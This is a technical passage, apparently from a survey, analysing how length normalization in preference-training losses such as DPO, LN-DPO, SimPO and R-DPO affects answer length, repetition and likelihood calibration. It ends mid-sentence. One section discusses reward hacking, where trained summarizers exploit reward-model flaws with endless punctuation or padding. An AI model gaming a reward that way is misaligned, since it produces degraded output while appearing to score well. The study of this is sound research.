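The training data also differ, since UltraFeedback's original pairs contain a clear length gap and the on-policy pairs in these experiments do not. Dividing by length helped DPO only on the original pairs, which makes sense if it mainly helps by limiting what the model learns from a length gap. But Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct also differ in their starting point and in which models generated the answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap. A cleaner test would train the same model on two sets of on-policy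 pairs, one with a length gap and one without.

Tuning can change scores as much as dividing by length does. On MT-Bench, Liao and colleagues found that DPO worked fairly well for Mistral-Base with β = 0.01, but every other value they tried gave much lower scores, sometimes lower than the model's score before preference training. The training curves looked similar for all the values. If an ablation adds or removes length normalization and either keeps the old β or guesses a new one, the difference in scores could therefore reflect how well that β was chosen.

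The SimPO paper's comparison of RRHF and SLiC-HF partly avoids this problem. Both are ranking losses without a reference policy, and both add a supervised term on the preferred answer. RRHF uses the average log-probability, while SLiC-HF uses the sum and adds a margin. Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately. RRHF has the higher length-controlled win rate on three of the four models, by 0.7 points for Mistral-Base, 1.2 for Mistral-Instruct and 4.4 for Llama-3-Instruct. SLiC-HF is slightly ahead on Llama-3-Base. With separate tuning, the advantage of averaging is much smaller than the 10 to 13 points in the SimPO ablation, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

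Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, so only differences within a single set of runs are informative about the effect of length normalization. Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and measured a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% for SimPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* used their training settings but GPT-4o mini as the judge, and reports 56.8%. DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard was 32.6% in the first paper and 54.0% in the second.

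### Crediting one design choice

Length normalization is one of three differences between SimPO and DPO, so it may not explain SimPO's lead over DPO, although that lead is often cited in its favour. The lead also varies with the data. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to rank the Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers, DPO and SimPO had identical raw win rates of 47.5%. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was still higher, at 53.7% compared with 48.2%, because its answers were 11% shorter. The experiment did not separate the effects of the three differences.

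Gorbatovski and colleagues compared many preference losses under a common procedure in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* and found that much of the reported difference between methods disappeared. ORPO, which had seemed weaker than DPO, performed comparably once it had a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning and a tuned β. Whether a loss compares two answers or scores each one separately mattered more than the formula for the score. The choice between a sum and an average is a choice of formula, so a gain from it is convincing only if both versions had the same starting model, the same data and an equally thorough search over β and the learning rate. None of the ablations above is reported in enough detail to confirm all of these conditions.

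### Current use of LN-DPO

Developers have adopted LN-DPO despite the mixed evidence. The *Tulu 3* team chose it in 2024 after comparing it with ordinary DPO and SimPO in their own pipeline. That comparison is a good reason to use LN-DPO in that pipeline, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length because it was between whole configurations.

*Limite 1B* (2026) is a small-scale example of length normalization. With answers of 250 tokens, its β of 5 is equivalent to β = 0.02 in standard DPO, well within the usual range. Its stated reason for normalizing is that the summed reward gap partly reflects length. That reason concerns the formula, so it would apply even to data with no length gap, but in the Mistral experiments dividing by length helped DPO only when the data had such a gap.

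The published ablations cover a narrow range of models. Those described here used Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024) and tested them mainly on open-ended chat. Grinsztajn and colleagues' summarization experiment is one of the few on another task. Results could differ for larger models and other kinds of data, particularly where correct answers have a natural length, as in code or mathematics.

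## Does length normalization favour short or repetitive answers?

Researchers introduced length normalization to keep answers from growing too long, but it may create other problems. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that it encourages a model to cut answers short. Predictable filler also raises the per-token average, so a model might learn to pad its answers or repeat itself. Both arguments rely on predictable tokens raising the average, but they imply opposite changes in length.

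### The URSLA conjecture

Gupta and colleagues, from Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Science, begin with how a model's uncertainty changes over the course of a text. Let A(y) be the average uncertainty per token, which is the average log-probability with its sign reversed. Their conjecture, the Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion (URSLA), is that for some non-empty set of coherent answers, A falls as the answer gets longer:

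∂A(y)/∂|y| < 0, where A(y) = −(1/|y|) · log π(y|x)

They reason that once a model has committed to a direction, each further token becomes easier to predict. As evidence, they plotted A against length for answers in UltraFeedback, and A fell with length under both the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B base models. They warn that the pattern may not hold for incoherent text, adversarial prompts and unfamiliar domains.

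Taken literally, the conjecture is weak, because a single such answer would make it true. The plot supports a stronger claim about the general trend, but it compares different answers rather than shorter and longer versions of the same one. Many different models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, so the long ones may differ from the short ones in other ways. The trend is still believable, because Meng and colleagues also found a positive correlation between length and average log-probability.

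A simple formula gives the same shape. Suppose each token has uncertainty b and the opening of an answer adds a fixed amount K to the total. Then A = b + K/|y|. With b = 0.6 and K = 20, A is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.65 for 400 and 0.625 for 800, so A falls steeply among short answers and stays nearly flat among long ones.

### Would a model cut rejected answers short?

Gupta and colleagues apply the conjecture to losses that lower the scores of rejected answers. Their own loss compares a set of preferred answers with a set of rejected ones. For a single pair with scores s⁺ and s⁻, it becomes SimPO's loss with a margin of log k, where k is the extra weight on rejected answers:

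−log[ exp(s⁺)/(exp(s⁺) + k · exp(s⁻)) ] = −log σ( s⁺ − s⁻ − log k )

With k = 2, their setting for Mistral-Base, the margin is 0.69. The argument therefore applies to SimPO as much as to REFA. It uses the chain rule for the length of the rejected answer:

∂L/∂|y⁻| = ∂L/∂A(y⁻) · ∂A(y⁻)/∂|y⁻|

The first factor is negative, because the loss falls when the rejected answer becomes more uncertain. The second is negative by the conjecture, so the product is positive and a shorter rejected answer would lower the loss. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model can reduce the loss by ending bad answers early, without learning what is wrong with them.

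This treats length as something that training can change, but in offline training the rejected answer is a stored text with a fixed length. Gradient descent follows the derivative with respect to the model's parameters, and changing those parameters can shorten the answers the model writes but not the texts in its dataset.

Suppose a stored rejected answer has 100 tokens, the first 20 with log-probability −1.5 each and the rest with −0.5. Its average is −0.7. A version that stopped after 20 tokens would average about −1.5, which is the gain claimed in the argument. But the loss is computed on the stored answer, never on the shorter version. If the model raises its chance of stopping after the twentieth token from almost zero to 20%, the stored answer's next token loses a fifth of its probability. Its log-probability falls by 0.22, and the average over all 100 tokens falls by 0.0022. Moving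 the same probability to a different word would lower the score by exactly as much. DPO's summed score would also fall by 0.22, so the effect doesn't depend on length normalization or the conjecture.

The loss makes stopping less likely at the end of the rejected answer. In the earlier toy model, rejecting a long answer makes stopping more likely overall and rejecting a short one makes it less likely, with or without length normalization.

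The lengths of rejected answers can change when a model generates its own training data in rounds. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues sampled five new answers per prompt in each round, and a separate reward model picked the best two and the worst two. A model that wrote shorter bad answers in one round would then train on them in the next. But the loss still treats each round's answers as fixed, and it does not reward the model for producing rejected answers that score low. Lengths could change between rounds for many reasons, so a change would not confirm the shortcut.

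The same reasoning gives a wrong prediction for summed scores. In another lemma, Gupta and colleagues argue that without length normalization, a model can lower its loss by writing very short answers, since short texts have higher summed log-probabilities. But when Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO, answers became longer in three of four comparisons.

### A weaker push toward short answers

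The URSLA trend can still affect SimPO through the pair weight w, which is larger when the policy ranks a pair wrongly. If long answers start with higher averages, SimPO initially favours them, so pairs where annotators chose the shorter answer get more weight.

With the uncertainties from the formula above, a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 and a 400-token answer has −0.65. For β = 2 and a margin of 1, w is 0.79 if the short answer is preferred and 0.67 if the long answer is. Training therefore favours short answers, because w is about 18% larger when they are preferred, but this difference shrinks as the model learns the labels. SimPO's optimum also favours short answers, since it requires equally good answers to have equal perplexity and long answers start with lower perplexity.

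LN-DPO does not have this tilt, because every pair starts with w = 0.5.

### What the measured lengths show

Gupta and colleagues add a penalty to the loss to counter the supposed shortcut. For each answer, the penalty is proportional to the probability of stopping where the answer ends, multiplied by the number of tokens by which the answer is shorter than the longest one for that prompt. They trained Mistral-Base with several strengths of this penalty and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2. Answers became longer as the penalty grew, and a moderate strength gave the best balance of win rates.

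Making the end marker less likely should lengthen answers under any loss, so the longer answers don't show that the model had been cutting bad answers short. The penalty applies to both preferred and rejected answers. On short rejected answers, the preference loss already makes stopping less likely, and the penalty adds to that effect. The penalty opposes the loss only on short preferred answers, where the loss makes stopping more likely. The gain in length may therefore come from the preferred answers, which have nothing to do with the shortcut. A more direct test would measure how often a trained model assigns high probability to the end marker in the middle of a rejected answer.

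Gupta and colleagues also describe SimPO's answers as terse compared with REFA's, but in their two sample comparisons, SimPO's shorter answers are complete. When asked for an email inviting friends to dinner, the SimPO model writes the invitation and signs off. The REFA model signs off, then adds a second farewell, suggests including a GIF and wishes the user luck, so the shorter email is arguably better.

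Other measurements do not show a consistent shortening. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues report the following mean answer lengths in characters:

| Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,899 | 1,837 | 1,825 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 1,571 | not reported | 1,833 |

SimPO shortened Llama's answers by 4%, but DPO, which does not divide by length, shortened them by 3%. Gemma's answers became 17% longer. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's answers were 26% longer than DPO's.

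Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. At regular intervals across many training runs, they recorded the average log-probability of the preferred answers and the length of the model's own outputs, and found no obvious correlation between the two. They summed log-probabilities for DPO and IPO but averaged them for the hinge loss, because averaging worked better there. The three losses differ in too many other ways to show how averaging affects length, but the result makes it unlikely that a model's output length simply follows the average log-probability of the preferred answers.

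Ahrabian and colleagues found that LN-DPO produced more concise answers. This could also happen without a preference for ending early, because the model may have learned less from the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers.

### Predictable padding raises the average

Length normalization might favour repetition because adding predictable tokens can raise an answer's average log-probability. An answer of 20 tokens with log-probability −1.5 each has a sum of −30 and an average of −1.5. Adding 20 nearly certain tokens with log-probability −0.05 each (a probability of about 95%) lowers the sum to −31 but raises the average to −0.775.

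| Padding tokens | Total tokens | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −30 | −1.5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 40 | −31 | −0.775 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 100 | −34 | −0.34 | 0.71 |
| 380 | 400 | −49 | −0.12 | 0.88 |

Padding raises an answer's average log-probability per token whenever the added tokens are more predictable than the existing ones on average. With enough padding, the average approaches −0.05, the padding's own average. The first 20 padding tokens raise SimPO's implicit reward by 1.45 at β = 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the padded version would then beat the original 81% of the time, ignoring SimPO's target margin.

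Repetition is an especially effective kind of padding because repeated text is easy for a model to predict. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that extract text from images, describes a feedback loop in which each occurrence of a phrase makes the next one more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measures this by giving a model the same sentence 100 times in a row and recording the average token probability for each copy.

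Suppose a response repeats a 20-token sentence, and the average log-probability per token is −1.5 in the first copy, −0.5 in the second, −0.1 in the third and −0.05 in each later copy. The average over the whole response rises from −1.5 with one copy to −1.0 with two, −0.7 with three and −0.245 with ten. The summed log-probability falls with every copy, from −30 with one to −49 with ten.

### Does a high score for padding produce padding?

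As with early stopping, the loss scores only the texts in the dataset, and the labels determine the direction of the update. Suppose annotators compare the original 20-token answer with the 40-token padded version. With β = 2 and a margin of 1, w is 0.92 if they reject the padded version and 0.39 if they prefer it. SimPO gives the padded version a high starting score, so training corrects that score more strongly when annotators reject the padding.

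Even if annotators rate the two versions equally, SimPO's optimum does not favour the padded one. At that optimum, equally good answers have the same average log-probability per token. If both averaged −1.5, their total log-probabilities would be −30 and −60, making the padded version about 10¹³ times less likely than the original. A model could produce most of this gap by making the first padding token extremely unlikely.

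Real datasets rarely contain the same answer with and without padding. Without such pairs, SimPO's loss does not penalize padded text, and SimPO has no reference policy to keep unfamiliar text near its old probability. The model's behaviour then depends on how it generalizes from other pairs. Runaway repetition is therefore possible, but the high average log-probability of repetitive text does not cause it, because training does not search for the text with the highest score.

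Padding gives a candidate a direct advantage when a search procedure generates many candidates and returns the one with the highest average log-probability. But the effect isn't necessarily large. When Stahlberg and Byrne searched exactly for the translations with the highest average log-probability, the results had 103% of the reference length.

### What a reference policy changes

In LN-DPO, padding affects the score only if the policy and the reference policy assign it different probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the first 20 tokens in the example a log-probability of −1.6, so each has a log-ratio of 0.1, and both policies give the padding −0.05.

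| Score | Original answer | With 20 padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratio (DPO) | 2 | 2 |
| Average log-ratio (LN-DPO) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average log-probability (SimPO) | −1.5 | −0.775 |

Padding leaves DPO's score unchanged and halves LN-DPO's. Training can raise the padding tokens' log-ratios only slightly. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so a token with a log-probability of −0.05 under the reference cannot have a log-ratio above 0.05. Even if the policy became certain of all 20 padding tokens, the average log-ratio would be 0.075, below the original 0.1.

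Padding that dilutes an answer's average log-ratio moves it toward zero, which raises a negative score. A poor answer's average could rise from −0.1 to −0.05, for example. Padding can therefore improve a bad answer's score under LN-DPO, but dilution alone cannot make the score positive.

At the optimum, however, an answer above the threshold c(x) gains log-probability in proportion to its length, so if annotators consider the two versions equally good, the padded one, which is twice as long, gains twice as much. The score divides this gain by length, so training has to raise the longer answer's log-probability further to match the label. LN-DPO is thus less prone than SimPO to scoring empty text highly, but it can still favour padding that annotators tolerate.

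Çağatan and Akgün also see the reference policy as a safeguard against length exploitation in losses that use sums. SimPO has no reference policy, and they consider it prone to severe length exploitation unless it divides by length.

### Length, reward and endless punctuation

Grinsztajn and colleagues compared how summary length and quality changed during training with and without length normalization in the loss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on human-written summaries from Reddit TL;DR, then trained it with DPO, IPO and the averaged version of each. Every run went through the preference data twice, about 1,200 steps in total.

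A separate reward model, trained on the human preferences, relabelled the preference pairs and scored the summaries that the trained models wrote. It agreed with the human labels on 89% of the training pairs but only about 72% of the validation pairs. The reported rewards therefore measure how well each method learned the reward model's scoring, which only partly matches human preferences.

Grinsztajn and colleagues tried five values of β for each method and selected the one with the highest final reward. They then repeated training with the best values and scored 1,024 summaries every 100 steps. The averaged versions of both DPO and IPO improved more slowly at first. They later reached higher rewards than the ordinary versions, then settled at a similar level. The averaged versions' summaries were shorter early in training but reached a higher peak length by the end of the second pass.

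Over the first one and a half training passes, the averaged versions had higher rewards at a given length. This is the paper's best evidence for length normalization, because it compares quality and length together and does not depend on a judge with a known bias towards long answers. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded the rest of training because the summaries had begun to degenerate.

They read the late summaries and found that some ended in "never-ending punctuation". They saw signs of this with all the methods but describe it as more pronounced with averaging. They interpret it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the measure of quality, or as overfitting.

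The examples in their appendix are less clear. They show each of the four models' summaries of two posts at four points in training. At the last point, three of the four summaries from the averaged versions end in stray asterisks or repeated punctuation, compared with one of the four from the ordinary versions. But that one, from ordinary DPO, is by far the worst, with roughly 300 alternating question and exclamation marks, while the longest run from an averaged version has fewer than 20. Some summaries attributed to the averaged versions earlier in training describe a different post, and the same text appears under both posts, so the appendix may contain mismatched outputs.

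The padding arithmetic does not explain these endings well. Ordinary DPO sums the log-ratios instead of averaging them, and it still produced the longest run of punctuation. In the averaged versions, a long run would have log-ratios near zero once the reference policy could also predict the pattern, so it would pull the score of a good summary toward zero.

Self-reinforcement is a more likely explanation. Once training has slightly raised the chance of another punctuation mark, or lowered the chance of stopping, each mark makes the next one more probable. The training data may contribute too. Li, Lan and colleagues (*Repetition In Repetition Out*, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output, and greatly reduced the latter by having the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. Informal Reddit posts may well contain runs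 of question and exclamation marks, but Grinsztajn and colleagues do not report how common such runs are in the summaries.

Averaging could still make such a loop start sooner, because it puts extra weight on the end markers of short answers, including rejected ones. The choice of β may also matter. The averaged runs used only 30 times the ordinary β, while TL;DR summaries average about 37 tokens, so the pull toward the reference policy was slightly weaker at typical lengths.

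The length of training is probably more important than either. Meng and colleagues made only one pass through their data, and the degenerate endings in this experiment appeared near the end of the second. In the SimPO ablation, by contrast, the version without length normalization produced long, repetitive text. SimPO can also become completely repetitive at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the top of its usual range, even though it divides by length. Repetition has therefore appeared with both sums and averages, and pushing a model too far from its starting point is a plausible common cause.

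## What happens to the likelihoods the model assigns to whole answers?

Preference training changes the likelihood (the probability under the policy) of every possible answer, not only of those in the dataset. Researchers sometimes ask whether the resulting likelihoods are "calibrated", but they use the word in three different ways.

In research on ranking losses, a model's likelihoods are called calibrated if better answers have higher likelihoods. This is the sense of "calibration" in SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), one of the losses compared earlier. Length normalization affects ranking directly, because the sum and the average of the token log-probabilities can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

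Preference calibration means that, for example, among pairs where the difference in implicit reward implies a 70% preference, annotators choose the favoured answer 70% of the time. With full coverage, DPO and LN-DPO both achieve this at their optimum. SimPO's margin prevents it. In the earlier example with γ = 1, the loss on a pair is lowest when the policy implies an 84% preference, although the true preference is 73%.

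Before training reaches the optimum, dividing by length also affects preference calibration. In the earlier example, where every token's log-probability moved by 0.1 in the right direction, DPO predicts the label with 69% confidence for the 400-token pair and 51% for the 20-token pair, while LN-DPO predicts both with 62% confidence. Which pattern is better calibrated depends on whether annotators agree more about long answers than short ones.

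In question answering, "calibration" usually means confidence calibration. If a model gives each of many answers an 80% probability of being correct, about 80% of them should be correct. Preference losses contain no separate information about correctness, so length normalization can affect confidence calibration only through its effect on next-token probabilities.

### Ranking by average and by sum

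Meng and colleagues checked how a DPO-trained model ranked its own training pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the pairs. Even among pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half were in the wrong order by average log-probability. SimPO removes this mismatch because it uses the average log-probability as its reward.

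SimPO's implicit reward agreed with held-out labels more often than DPO's did. This comparison is fairer because each model is evaluated with the score it was trained on, but it doesn't show which policy writes better answers.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy both ways. Ranking accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher likelihood. The table gives results for the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with several human votes per pair. Zephyr and Tulu 2 are openly released models with versions from before and after DPO.

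| Model | By average (%) | By sum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained only | 50.2 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained only | 53.2 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B before DPO | 54.5 | 41.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after DPO | 54.3 | 42.1 |
| Tulu-2-7B before DPO | 53.2 | 41.9 |
| Tulu-2-7B after DPO | 53.4 | 42.1 |

Ranking by sum does worse than chance, possibly because of answer length rather than because the models favour bad answers. Chen and colleagues point out that preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their summed log-probability. If length decides the order in most pairs, every model should have nearly the same accuracy by sum. The results in the table fit that explanation, as do those on the test pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit replies, where all fourteen models scored between 23% and 25%.

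The averages are close to chance, and DPO barely changes either measure. The reason is that DPO's loss rewards an improvement over the reference policy, whichever answer was more likely at the start. Let c be the reference policy's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer:

c = log[πref(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁺|x)]

The difference in DPO's implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers is β(log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] + c). The policy therefore gives the preferred answer at least as high a likelihood as the rejected one only when this difference is at least βc. Chen and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the loss, which must be at most −log σ(βc). The same proof works for LN-DPO if per-token averages replace the summed log-probabilities.

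Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.6 under the reference policy, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −0.5. The sums are −120 and −50, so c = 70, while the averages differ by only 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693 under both DPO and LN-DPO. DPO must reduce it to 0.403 with β = 0.01, or to 0.0009 with β = 0.1, before the preferred answer has the higher sum. LN-DPO with β = 1.5 only has to reduce it to 0.621 before the preferred answer has the higher average.

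Even at DPO's optimum, the model can rank answers wrongly by summed log-probability. If 75% of annotators prefer the longer answer and β = 0.1, the optimum moves the log-ratio by (log 3)/0.1, or about 11, which is far less than 70. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on the Anthropic dialogues. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

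They see this as a flaw in DPO and estimate that a perfect optimum would rank far more pairs correctly. Their estimates cover values of β from 0.01 to 10, and the lowest accuracy by sum is 67%. That figure is hard to reconcile with their formula, because at β = 10 even a unanimous vote moves the log-ratio by only about 0.7. The gap between actual and ideal accuracy is more credible at the small values of β that people normally use with DPO.

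Neither paper reports how models rank answers by summed log-probability after SimPO training, and that ranking could differ from the ranking by average. In UltraFeedback, preferred answers have a mean length of 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. If a preferred and a rejected answer of those lengths average −0.8 and −0.9 per token, SimPO ranks them correctly. But their sums are −215.2 and −211.5, so the model is about 40 times as likely to write the rejected answer.

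In practice the model will write neither text, since both probabilities are below 10⁻⁹¹. How a model ranks two particular long texts is therefore little evidence of what it generates, whether the ranking uses sums or averages.

Experiments also show that likelihood and quality can come apart:

- In the Pythia runs of Chen and colleagues, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved away from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell.
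- Shi and colleagues compared the average log-probability of preferred answers with the quality of the model's own outputs, as judged by a reward model. A curve fitted the results about 25% better than a straight line, and raising the likelihood did not consistently improve quality.
- Meng and colleagues found that a larger γ made SimPO rank more held-out pairs correctly but reduced the average log-probability of preferred answers. The win rate first rose and then fell.

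### Why both likelihoods can fall

A pairwise loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 10, the loss falls as much as if training had raised the preferred answer's by 5 and left the rejected answer's unchanged. The probability taken from both has to go to other answers, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

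Displacement can occur even with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

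Length normalization could not have prevented the result with "No" and "Never", because for answers of equal length it only rescales β. It can matter when lengths differ. Let u⁺ and u⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' summed log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along u⁺ − u⁻, so the preferred answer loses likelihood if

u⁺ · u⁻ > ‖u⁺‖²

LN-DPO and SimPO move the parameters along u⁺/|y⁺| − u⁻/|y⁻| instead, and the condition becomes

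u⁺ · u⁻ > (|y⁻|/|y⁺|) · ‖u⁺‖²

If the preferred answer is longer, the right-hand side is smaller, so displacement starts more easily than in DPO. The reverse holds if the preferred answer is shorter. With UltraFeedback's mean lengths, the threshold is 13% lower. These conditions describe one step on one pair, but training combines steps from many pairs.

The left-hand side is large when raising one answer's likelihood also raises the other's. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues find that displacement is strongest when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers from the data prevented the collapse in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term that directly raises the likelihood of preferred answers.

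Mathematics scores give indirect evidence that such a supervised term matters more than averaging. When Meng and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 68.7% before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. It solved between 64.6% and 67.4% after training with each of the four losses that have a supervised term, of which RRHF and ORPO use averages and SLiC-HF and CPO use sums. In one exception to this pattern, RRHF reduced Mistral-Base's score from 28.1% to 4.8%.

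### Holding a pair's likelihood in place

Im and colleagues try to prevent displacement by keeping the total likelihood of each pair constant. They illustrate this with three answers, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Annotators prefer B to A, and C is not in the data. Suppose training reduces A's likelihood to 0.1 and B's to 0.2 but leaves C's at 0.3. The total is now 0.6, and dividing by that total raises C's probability to 0.5. If A and B had kept their combined likelihood of 0.7, B could still have become twice as likely as A (0.467 against 0.233), and C would have stayed at 0.3.

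For real answers, they add a penalty to the loss that uses the geometric means of the token probabilities:

λ · ( log[ (g(y⁺|x) + g(y⁻|x)) / (gref(y⁺|x) + gref(y⁻|x)) ] )²

Here gref is the geometric mean under the reference policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Im and colleagues chose geometric means because the probabilities of long answers are tiny and very sensitive to length. Adding the penalty to LN-DPO gives the method they call N-DPO, and adding it to SimPO gives N-SimPO.

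But an answer's geometric mean is not its probability, so keeping the sum of the means constant does not keep the total probability constant. Suppose two 100-token answers both start with a geometric mean of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is still 1 and the penalty is zero, but the combined probability of the two answers has grown by a factor of about 41 million. It is still far too small to noticeably reduce the probability of other answers. The penalty is better understood as an anchor for typical token likelihoods than as a fix for the missing normalization in the three-answer example.

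The same paper shows that a few tokens cause much of the displacement. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically about −10. A single token at −10 makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, yet it lowers the average log-ratio of a 300-token answer by only 0.033. The average can therefore stay stable while the probability of the exact answer falls sharply. The large effect of single tokens also helps explain how generation can improve while dataset answers become less likely, since the model may have become much less likely to produce just one word in them.

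After DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.9% of tokens counted as outliers. Their average log-ratio was −4.1, and by a rough calculation they account for about 68% of the net fall in log-probability. Displacement on this model was greater after N-DPO, with an average log-ratio over all tokens of −0.48, compared with −0.30 after DPO, and the outliers fell further too. N-DPO used three times DPO's learning rate, which may be part of the reason. When the penalty was added to SimPO at the same learning rate, it reduced the average fall from 0.93 to 0.81.

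Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback. In each cell below, the first number is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, and the second is the change in the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests after preference training.

| Model | DPO | N-DPO | SimPO | N-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 / −2.8 | 25.5 / −1.0 | 26.3 / −3.3 | 26.1 / −3.4 |
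| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 / −3.3 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 26.7 / +1.1 | 25.5 / +3.7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 / −1.6 | 9.9 / +0.7 | 5.2 / −0.7 | 8.7 / −4.8 |

N-DPO beats DPO on both measures for all three models, but it differs from DPO in the penalty and the division by length. The paper describes N-DPO's gain in win rate on Llama as more than 20%, but a rise from 21.7 to 25.0 is 15%. SimPO already divides by length, so comparing it with N-SimPO comes closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. N-SimPO's win rate was slightly lower than SimPO's on two models and higher on OLMo, where its test scores dropped by 4 points more than SimPO's.

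An ablation that sets λ to zero gives results for LN-DPO. Its length-controlled win rates were 20.2% for Mistral, 28.5% for Llama and 7.3% for OLMo, and adding the penalty raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO's scores differ between the ablation and the main results (29.4% and 25.0% on Llama, for example), so the runs may not be comparable. This makes it uncertain whether LN-DPO really scores 7 points higher than DPO on Llama and 3 points lower on Mistral, as a comparison with the DPO scores in the table would suggest. The paper does not report knowledge and reasoning scores for LN-DPO, so it is unclear how much of N-DPO's advantage on those tasks comes from averaging.

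### Missing measurements of calibration error

None of these studies measured calibration error before and after length-normalized training, for either preferences or correctness. Im and colleagues report how often the implicit reward agrees with the labels and the mean difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers. Applying the logistic function to that mean difference gives a rough idea of the model's confidence. The table uses their results for λ = 0.025.

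| Model | N-DPO, accuracy (%) | N-DPO, implied confidence (%) | N-SimPO, accuracy (%) | N-SimPO, implied confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.6 | 91 | 82.2 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.1 | 96 | 78.6 | 99.8 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 76.0 | 93 | 65.2 | 58 |

Five of the six models appear overconfident, and the sixth, OLMo with N-SimPO, appears slightly underconfident. That model used β = 0.3, while the other two N-SimPO models used β = 3, so the scale of the implicit reward probably matters a great deal. These figures are only suggestive, because a few very large differences can inflate the mean. They also cannot show the effect of length normalization, because all six models divide by length and the paper gives no corresponding figures for ordinary DPO.

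There is even less evidence on confidence calibration. Meng and colleagues suggest that choosing γ involves a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping likelihoods well calibrated, but they leave this to future work. A direct test would be to train the same model once with DPO and once with LN-DPO, tuning β separately for each, and then compare predicted preferences with actual votes, and confidence with correctness, for answers of different lengths.

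## Which other length corrections keep the original objective?

LN-DPO's ideal policy maximizes |y| · (r(x,y) − c(x)) with the usual KL penalty, rather than the reward r behind the labels. Several other methods correct for length without dividing by it. One way to compare them is by whether the ideal policy still maximizes a KL-regularized objective whose reward someone can write down before training and defend. Both conditions on the reward matter because every policy is optimal for some reward.

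### R-DPO charges for each token

Park and colleagues put the correction into the objective and then derived the loss. Their method, regularized DPO (R-DPO), subtracts α from the reward for every token:

maximize E[r(x,y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

DPO's derivation applies with r − α|y| in place of r, so the optimal policy is πref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x). Solving for the reward behind the labels gives

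r(x,y) = β · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + α|y| + β · log Z(x)

The last term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)] + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻| )

The sign of the length term is easy to get wrong because the term penalizes length yet raises the margin when the preferred answer is longer. The plus sign is correct because the term accounts for part of the annotators' choice, which leaves the policy less to learn from the pair. With α = 0.005 and a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term adds 0.5, and the pair starts with a weight w of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, w starts at 0.62. A minus sign would swap these weights and make the policy optimal for r + α|y|, which rewards length.

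In the earlier example with four answers, R-DPO and LN-DPO correct for length in different ways:

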